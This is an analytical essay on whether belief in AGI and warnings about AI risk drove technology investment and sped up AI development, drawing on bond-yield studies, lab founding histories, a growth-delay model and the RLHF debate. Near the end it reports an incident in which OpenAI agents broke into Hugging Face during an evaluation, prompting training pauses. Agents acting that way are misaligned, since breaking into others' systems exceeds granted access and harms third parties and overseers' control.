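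Yields therefore moved in the opposite direction from the one that Chow and colleagues would predict for good news about AI. In the simplest model, an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. It would be odd if investors had reacted to better AI by expecting less from it, so economists have looked for other explanations:

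- Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, as Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports. The gains could go mainly to people who own risky assets, leaving the people who buy safe bonds expecting to be poorer.
- Howard Kung and James Paron question the gloomy reading in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Kung and his co-authors suggest that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.
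- Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't one thing. For example, people who expected AI to bring expensive new medical treatments might save more in order to afford them.

The type of release seems to matter too. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

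If belief in AGI can push interest rates either up or down, we can't use bond yields to measure how strong that belief is. Andrews and Farboodi's result is still good evidence that investors treat new models as important economic news, but a change of 0.1 percentage points could happen without anybody expecting machines as capable as people. Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily and it is hard to rule out the effects of other news. In any case, bond investors' beliefs affect capex mainly when companies have to borrow, which the largest ones barely needed to do for AI before 2025.

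### Does talk of AGI sell the investment?

Some critics think AGI matters mostly as a sales pitch. In a 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, *AI Generated Business*, the journalist Brian Merchant argued that the promise of AGI helped OpenAI raise money while it was still looking for a business that could pay for its computers. This could be true whether or not OpenAI's leaders believed in AGI. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) similarly describes OpenAI's mission as a way to gather money and talent, and one that worked better because the goal was vague. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres give more weight to sincere belief. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they find among the people who founded and funded the labs. If they are right, belief in AGI has driven spending at the labs.

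The critics' case is strong for labs that depend on outside money, and it extends indirectly to the large companies that supply them with computing. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on commitments from OpenAI for two gigawatts of computing on Amazon's chips, and from Anthropic for five. At an illustrative $30 billion per gigawatt to build and equip, seven would cost $210 billion. That is almost as much as Amazon plans to spend on everything in 2026, though it would be spread over several years. Amazon's spending can therefore depend on its customers' belief in AGI even if Jassy doesn't share it. This indirect dependence is on a much larger scale than Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019, but it is only partial, because the labs also use rented computers to serve paying customers, and other companies might have served those customers if the labs hadn't existed.

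The case is weaker as an explanation of how the large companies persuade their own shareholders. Shareholders were unenthusiastic in late 2026. After the October results, the four companies and other technology giants lost almost $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13%. Shares in Microsoft, which still had cash left over after its capex, changed little. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which only 16% of fund managers wanted companies in general to increase capital spending. If executives were using AGI to justify their capex to these investors, it wasn't working. They kept spending anyway, and Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, doesn't need other shareholders' approval.

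PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% expected to raise it, although many thought they would wait years for a return. This demand supports the claim that cloud companies invest because they expect returns, because they get paid whether or not their customers benefit. But AGI narratives may still influence those customers. A manager who has heard that AI will soon do most office work may buy it early for fear of being left behind.

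Fear of rivals explains much of the rest, particularly at Google. Its search advertising brings in roughly $250 billion a year, and chatbots could take some of it. Finance.ua reports that Google's managers have admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. The break-even test above counts only new revenue, so it leaves out this motive. Google could lose money on AI answers and still be right to offer them if its users would otherwise go to ChatGPT.

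*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy profoundly but took decades to spread because people and organisations had to change how they worked. On this view, companies can be right to expect large profits from AI even if it never replaces most workers, so they could invest heavily without believing in AGI. This is a better explanation of why they are building data centres than of why they are building them so quickly. Buildings and power lines will still be useful if customers are slow to arrive, but a server bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete by 2032. A company that agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to double its capex every 15 months, unless it feared losing its customers to a company that disagreed.

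## Did the belief in AGI come from risk warnings?

DeepMind and OpenAI exist because their founders believed in AGI. Warnings about AI could have contributed to their founding by convincing people that AGI was possible, or by giving people who already thought so a reason to start at once. But those who gave the warnings and those who built the labs may also have got the idea of AGI from the same books and forecasts, in which case the belief would have existed without the warnings.

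### Commitments and warnings by date

| Date | Companies' commitments | Best-known warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Google Brain starts | – |
| July–December 2012 | Baidu starts its deep learning work; Google releases its neural speech recogniser and wins the auction for Hinton's company | – |
| January 2013 | Baidu announces its Institute of Deep Learning | – |
| December 2013 | Facebook announces its AI lab | – |
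| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | – |
| July 2014 | – | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| August–October 2014 | – | Elon Musk says AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then compares it to summoning a demon |
| January 2015 | – | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial |

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that people might lose control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. When his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Google Brain was three years old and Google already owned DeepMind. The famous warnings therefore can't have caused any of the first commitments. They could still have raised later budgets, and less famous warnings could have had an effect before 2014.

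There was a small earlier debate, whose best-known figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. According to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, he set out in the early 2000s to create a community of people alert to the dangers of AGI, and succeeded. Most AI researchers had little to do with the debate. A speaker on the Metacast podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that before a meeting in 2015, the people building AI and the people worried about it mostly didn't talk to each other. Some of the builders feared that the warnings would hurt funding, the opposite of the effect that the warnings claim requires.

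A debate this small could have influenced the early investments only through a few well-placed people. Several of them were connected with DeepMind.

### DeepMind's first investors

In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Ferriss that he thought a 2009 lecture by Shane Legg led to the founding of DeepMind. Legg argued that superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 because algorithms were improving, computers were getting faster and more data was going online. He then said that it might threaten humanity. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he turned the question back on them, almost giggling. Legg's warning came in the same talk as his forecast, but depended on it.

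Legg met Demis Hassabis that same year at University College London. All three of DeepMind's founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, and Metz and colleagues report that the founders thought their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. The danger was therefore one of their reasons for building AGI themselves. Someone who already thinks AGI is possible can decide that it is worth funding now because they fear what others might build.

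Yudkowsky's circle also led them to their first investor, Peter Thiel. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Hodson writes that Hassabis spoke there in August 2010 about approaches to building AGI, and hesitated before saying the word. According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference. Metz and colleagues write that they met at a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Yudkowsky introduced them. Both accounts could be true if Thiel held the party for people at the conference.

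Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million. That was about 5% of what Google later paid for Hinton's three-person company, but it was enough to start a lab in 2010. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports that Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, and that Thiel encouraged his partners to make unpopular bets. People who worried about AI provided the introduction, but the investors seem to have paid mainly because they hoped for an unusually large return.

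### Would anyone else have paid?

Hassabis didn't have many alternatives in 2010. He told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to get his attention by talking about chess, which both men loved. Few people would prepare that long for one investor if others were willing to invest. But the year of preparation also means that he had chosen Thiel long before the party, and he might have found another way to reach him.

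According to Mallaby's book, which Ferriss quotes, the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier. Gammon's interest in AGI had nothing to do with warnings about its risks. He saw a "deeply religious aspect" to AGI and described it as finding God's algorithm. But he was only one person, and he had not yet invested.

Two years later, DeepMind was easier to fund. Neuron Makers, a website, lists the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing among its early backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on AI risk, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Mallaby's biography reports that Thiel declined to invest more in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If even Thiel considered it mainstream, other investors were probably willing to fund it by then.

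Without Thiel, DeepMind would therefore probably have started a year or two later, and it might have been weaker. In 2010 it could hire researchers hardly anyone else wanted. By the time of the sale, according to The AI Corner, researchers it paid about £100,000 a year were getting offers of $10 million. A start-up founded in 2012 would have had to compete with Google and Baidu for the same people from the start.

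Private investors probably couldn't have kept DeepMind independent for long either. Hassabis has estimated that he would have needed $7 billion to build a real competitor, 10 to 20 times what start-ups could then raise. Investors worried about AI could help him start DeepMind, but he needed a large company to keep it going.

For the warnings community to have caused Google's purchase in this way, three things must be true:

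1. Hassabis would not have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky.
2. No other investor would have taken Thiel's place soon enough.
3. Google would not have wanted a DeepMind that started a year or two later.

If each of these had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. These odds are illustrative, but this link is weaker than the story of the party suggests. It also connects a community to a purchase, which doesn't show that a warning led anyone to believe in AGI.

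### Musk as a go-between

Musk is a better example of somebody who heard a warning and then paid for AGI research. He met Hassabis in about 2012, at a conference that Thiel's fund organised, and later showed him around SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch there, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there and destroyed them. Metz and colleagues write that Musk was speechless because he hadn't thought of that danger, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

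This comes close to the evidence needed to show that belief in AGI came from risk warnings, since Musk apparently hadn't considered the danger until he heard about it, and he then invested. But he invested his own money, not a company's, and Metz and colleagues don't say how much. Hassabis was also looking for rich supporters at the time, so his warning served as a sales pitch. He had believed in AGI for many years before giving that warning.

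Mallaby's biography reports that Musk bragged to Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind, which may have prompted Google to buy the company. The timing is tight but possible, because Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. But Page had been calling AI the ultimate version of Google since 2000, and he saw DeepMind's Atari program for himself. Mark Zuckerberg became interested too, and nobody has reported that he needed a tip from Musk. Musk's boast probably made Page pay attention sooner, perhaps by some months, but Musk was telling him about a promising investment, not warning him about AI.

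When Page heard Musk's warning, he rejected it. Metz and colleagues place the argument between the two men at a birthday party in July 2015, but Fortune (2023) cites Walter Isaacson's account of a similar argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, shortly before Musk approached Hassabis. They may have argued on both occasions. If Isaacson's date is right, Page heard the warning before he bought DeepMind, and it didn't deter him. Nor was it the source of his belief in AGI, which he had already held for more than a decade.

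Musk then tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. His fear of AI therefore gave Google another rival for the company, although Facebook was probably the more serious one.

OpenAI is the strongest link between warnings and later corporate budgets. In 2011 Legg said that too few people were aware of AI risk, but that more awareness could be a "double edged sword", because companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2015, when Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others because he was convinced that Page was wrong about the danger and angry that he had lost DeepMind. Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, later gave the lab a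 grant partly to get a seat on its board, as *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* explains. But OpenAI began almost two years after Google bought DeepMind, and it didn't attract large sums from a big company until Microsoft invested in 2019.

Musk also made a commercial case directly to Microsoft for supporting OpenAI. After he spoke to Satya Nadella in June 2017, he told colleagues that the project would be "a major opportunity for Microsoft to promote Azure", according to GeekWire. He thought there was a good chance that Microsoft would agree, but it refused because of the cost. The only known discussion of his fears at Microsoft is in Eric Horvitz's email, which did not present them as a reason to invest. This is the weakest of the links, since Musk's pitch contained no warning and raised no money.

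### Other sources of the belief

Hassabis was interested in general AI long before he met Legg or Yudkowsky. IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* reports that he preferred general AI as a student at Cambridge, where he graduated in 1997, while most of his classmates were learning to build programs for particular tasks. He had already helped to make Theme Park, a computer game that Fast Company Middle East describes as a pioneering use of AI in a simulation. His belief seems to have grown out of chess, games and programming rather than warnings about risk.

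By his own account, Legg's belief in AGI came from an optimist, Ray Kurzweil, who welcomed the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Legg told TIME that he first put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028 when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. He still held that forecast in 2023. He took it seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003, and later came to regard AI as the greatest risk of the century.

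*Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* argues the opposite, that Yudkowsky's ideas caught on in a way that Kurzweil's did not. More people may have organised their lives around Yudkowsky's ideas, but Kurzweil could influence DeepMind through a single reader like Legg, and Google eventually hired Kurzweil himself. The two circles also overlapped. In 2012 Yudkowsky's institute sold the Singularity Summit's name to Kurzweil's Singularity University, so the conference evidently appealed both to people who were worried about AGI and to people who were hopeful about it.

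The evidence that science fiction led DeepMind's founders to believe in AGI is weak. They named the company partly after Deep Thought, the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Hassabis also identified with the hero of *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains to save humanity from aliens, according to Mallaby's biography. But a novel like that could make someone feel responsible for the future without persuading him that AGI was possible, and people also choose names and heroes that fit ambitions they already have.

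Legg's forecast mostly failed to persuade the scientists behind deep learning. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought he was "pretty crazy", and they changed their minds only in 2023. Legg used to tell DeepMind applicants how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, to see how they reacted, and many found it "completely bonkers". Yet Google, Baidu and Microsoft were bidding for Hinton's methods in 2012, so the companies could get the technology from people who neither expected AGI soon nor warned about it.

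### Cause or common source?

Warnings and belief in AGI often appear together because both start from the idea that machines could become more intelligent than people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That sentence contains both a promise and a warning, so someone who founded a lab after reading it may have been responding to either.

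If nobody had ever warned about AI but the forecasts, the novels and the faster computers had existed anyway, Hassabis would still have wanted to build general AI, Legg would have read Kurzweil, and Page would have wanted a perfect search engine. For these three, a common source explains the belief better than the warnings do. DeepMind's founders didn't need fear to believe in AGI, though it may have made them more eager to be first, and it was certainly why they asked for an ethics board.

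By contrast, Musk's interest seems to have started with a warning, and Altman wrote in the same tweet that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". The tweet is not ideal evidence, because Yudkowsky had blamed AI developers for humanity's coming destruction and Altman was teasing him by giving him credit for speeding it up. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also relies on Altman's word for Yudkowsky's part in founding OpenAI, so it isn't independent confirmation. But Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding fits what Metz and colleagues found, and he had little to gain by inventing the rest.

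Warnings therefore probably led a few people who were rich or good at raising money to believe in AGI. There is no sign that they persuaded anyone who controlled a large company's budget before 2014.

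## How far could the warnings have moved the timeline?

The effect of the warnings in months depends on how much investment would have been missing without them and how long it would have taken to make up the difference. Nobody can measure either directly, but a simple model shows which guesses matter and how extreme they would have to be to produce a long delay.

### A model of the delay

Let s be the share of the relevant investment that depended on AGI belief, w the part of that belief that came from warnings, and r the part of the missing money that other investors would have replaced. Then:

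loss = s × w × (1 − r)

Suppose companies spent $100 million on training large models. If $50 million of that depended on belief in AGI, and warnings produced 40% of that belief, the warnings account for $20 million. If other investors would have replaced half of the $20 million, total spending without the warnings would have been $10 million, or 10%, lower.

If investment multiplies by g every year, a world that has lost part of it must wait until growth has made up the gap:

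delay in years = −ln(1 − loss) / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, so even losing half of it would mean a delay of only 5.2 months.

| Case | s | w | r | Loss | Delay at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-oriented labs' highest estimated share of AI spending in 2017, all due to warnings | 9% | 100% | 0% | 9% | 3 weeks |
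| The $100 million example | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3 to 4 weeks |
| All the investment depended on AGI belief | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 months |
| Warnings produced nearly all of it, and nobody else would have paid | 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 17 months |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Google and Baidu, which had their own reasons to pay for deep learning. The estimate in the first row may be too low, because it counts all AI spending as relevant. If only the largest training runs matter, the labs' share was much higher.

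The exact growth rate matters less. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended using 4x to 5x a year. At 4x, the last two delays become 2.5 months and 20 months.

### If the warnings changed the growth rate

In the model so far, warnings change investment once, and it then grows as before. The growth rate is the most important guess in the model, because the delay could be much longer if warnings also slowed growth. If computing grows fivefold each year, it increases 3,125-fold in five years. At threefold growth, the same increase takes about 7.3 years (ln 3,125 / ln 3), a delay of 2.3 years. Over ten years the delay doubles to 4.6 years, while a one-off loss of 25% still causes a two-month delay.

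*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) finds the same contrast in what AI systems can do. It defines a system's "time horizon" as how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Halving every system's time horizon would delay the first system able to do a month's work by 0.6 years, while making each doubling take twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

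Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect these forecasts to computing power. They assume that a system's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also require computing power. Since computing power and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

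If spending follows OpenAI's own forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model's projected date for the first system to complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. But the trend flattened for the largest models, and the researchers didn't consider evidence from two families decisive.

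Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year and that chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Multiplying these gives about 5.2, close to the annual growth in training computing. If training computing grew by a factor of 3 instead, spending would only double each year (2 × 1.49 ≈ 3). For warnings to have changed the growth rate that much, they would have to account for this difference in spending every year.

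A smaller change is more plausible. Epoch AI's earlier research found that the computing used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. If growth had stayed fourfold instead of rising to fivefold, five years' progress would have taken 5.8 years, or about ten months longer. The comparison is rough because the slower figure covers more kinds of model and includes some from DeepMind and OpenAI. Even so, the warnings could explain only part of those ten months.

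### What money leaves out

In the model, progress depends only on money. If algorithms would have improved at the same pace whatever anyone spent, the delays would be shorter. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each year's improvement in algorithms is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much computing. With computing itself growing 5-fold a year, the combined growth is 17.5-fold, so a 25% loss would cause a delay of five weeks and a 90% loss a delay of ten months. If computing grew only 3-fold a year, those five years' progress would take about 13 months longer, instead of 28.

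But the model could underestimate the effect of warnings that brought talented people into the field. When the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, one researcher could matter far more than their salary would suggest. Dario Amodei's insistence on scaling up at OpenAI also cost nothing in itself, but it changed how the lab used a whole supercomputer.

Improving chips would have limited how long a delay could last. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, the price of a given amount falls about 54-fold in ten years, so the $49 million of computing behind GPT-3 would cost less than $1 million. By then a university or a curious engineer might try training a model that size, even if no large company had. But AI customers pay for some of the improvement in chips, so prices might have fallen more slowly without them.

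Late spenders can also catch up. After five years of growing 3-fold a year, computing would have grown 243-fold, compared with 3,125-fold at 5-fold a year. If companies then realised what they had missed and raised growth to 10-fold a year, they would reach 3,125-fold 6.1 years after the start, compared with 7.3 years if they had stayed at the slower rate. After 3.7 years at the faster rate, they would match a world that had grown 5-fold a year throughout. Construction limits how fast they could do this, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

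A demonstration can have the opposite effect and prompt many companies to invest at once. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. If it had grown 2.5 times in 2023, sales would have reached their end-of-2023 level almost a year later (ln 2.4 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.96). The two releases probably account for less than that, because Nvidia also had a new chip to sell. Crediting them with the whole difference also assumes that no other chatbot would have had the same effect soon afterwards.

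### How much did ChatGPT's release matter?

Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Christiano intended it as a step towards making advanced AI safe, but OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Fear of AI may thus have sped up its development by making models more useful, without first persuading an investor to believe in AGI.

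In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended RLHF research and offered what he called a wild guess that his years at OpenAI had brought powerful AI a few days closer. Oliver Habryka, a critic, replied in the comments that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed much of that to RLHF.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT had its effect because people didn't realise how good language models already were, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also argued that if OpenAI's founding, the transformer, GPT-3 and every other important event got this much credit, the total would be far larger than the amount by which investment could have varied. He later conceded that effects don't add up so simply. If 100 independent causes each push investment up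 or down by $10 billion, many cancel out, and the total typically varies by only $100 billion (√(100 × 10²) = 100).

The two came closer to agreeing when Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that this might speed up AGI by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the new money would go directly toward AGI and so count for three to five times as much as other AI investment, and that the race might have large effects of its own.

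The delay formula shows where Christiano and Habryka still disagreed. At g = 5, a lasting loss of 2% to 5% causes a delay of 5 to 12 days, close to Christiano's one or two weeks. Multiplying the loss by three to five gives a delay of two to nine weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from the race, which could have raised the growth rate.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether RLHF would have happened anyway. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence. A later commenter considered Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, commercially unviable because it had behaved so badly. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as Gwern Branwen guessed, then RLHF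 was very valuable. But that value would also have given people with no fear of AI a reason to invent it.

### Did safety advocates speed up the race?

In a broader version of Habryka's argument, henryaj blames people worried about AI for RLHF, OpenAI's scaling laws and the founding of Anthropic. On this account, companies wouldn't have wanted to fund training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars if they hadn't been able to predict the results. henryaj compares these researchers to the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction quiet, and pushed the American government to build a bomb only when Germany seemed to be building one. henryaj also argues that it isn't obvious anyone else was spending millions on language models when OpenAI scaled them up.

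But Baidu had published its own scaling curves in 2017, and Google had already used more than a third as much computing on a chatbot as GPT-3 would need. The argument is therefore stronger when it relies on conviction rather than discoveries, since OpenAI's leaders approved a model that nobody else had tried to build. Their decision may have brought a model like GPT-3 forward by about a year, though fear of AI was only one of their reasons. The essay also acknowledges that we don't know what would have happened otherwise.

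Some people in the AI safety community have guessed in forum discussions that the community sped up AGI by about five years or more. A one-off loss of investment could hardly produce a five-year delay, because at g = 5 it would require losing 99.97% of the investment. Anyone who believes in a five-year effect has to argue that the community changed the growth rate for many years and that nobody would have caught up later.

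Sam Altman thinks AI would have come anyway. He said on a podcast that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would (Fortune, 2025). He has an obvious interest in this argument, since it excuses his company from responsibility for the pace.

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* develops this in more detail through a story about a world where nobody warned about AI and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs develop language models for translation and office work. Investment grows much more slowly at first, but companies eventually notice that larger models work better. By then they can train a model as large as GPT-4 for a few million dollars. By 2027 they have mostly caught up with a forecast made in our world, but they pay far less attention to safety.

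The author says that none of this is evidence. The story also relies on the convenient assumption that ASML, which has a monopoly on the machines for making the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms, so manufacturers can expand quickly when demand arrives. Without that, catching up would take longer. The story is still a useful warning against assuming that a late start means an equally late finish.

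Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives reasons to doubt that someone else always steps in. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing huge numbers of people. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. In the delay model, that means r could be well below 1.

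Her examples don't settle how large r was for AI. Deep learning improved search and advertising for companies that already had the computers and the customers, so they had less reason to wait than the people who neglected penicillin. But her argument applies better to GPT-3, which had no product large enough to justify it in advance.

### How warnings slowed the work

Grace uses a simple game to show why people who fear AI might race to build it. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units instead. A player who builds alone loses 1 unit on average, so not building is better if the other player doesn't build. If the other player builds, a player loses an average of 10 units by doing nothing and only 6 by building.

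In this game, each player should do whatever the other does. The same warning could therefore make a lab stop if it expects its rivals to stop, and hurry if it expects them to continue. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google to be careful. Anthropic may have shown restraint early on, since henryaj notes that it released Claude as a private research preview before ChatGPT came out. But henryaj doesn't say whether Anthropic kept it private because it feared a race.

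In 2026 the leading labs paused some of their work. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

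Security failures triggered these pauses, and any company might stop a program that breaks into other people's computers. Warnings had led the labs to hire people who took such incidents seriously, which may have made the pauses longer or broader. A pause can delay a lab by roughly the length of the pause, and the field by less if rivals carry on. OpenAI's two-week pause was therefore about as long as the speedup Christiano estimated from ChatGPT's release, but far too short to cancel a year's acceleration.

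Longer delays would require more companies to stop. Grace quotes a guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would reach the same dangerous point perhaps a year later. If he is right, the two labs' lead can't have sped up AGI by much more than a year, unless Facebook was that close only because it had copied them. Grace suspects slowdowns could last much longer, because regulation and public distaste have often held other technologies back by more than a year or two.

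Catching up could reduce the effect of a slowdown, as it does the effect of a head start. Grace considered whether the money available for hardware might grow by a certain amount each year, so that spending it early would leave less for later and powerful AI would arrive at about the same time either way. She knew of no decisive analysis of that question.
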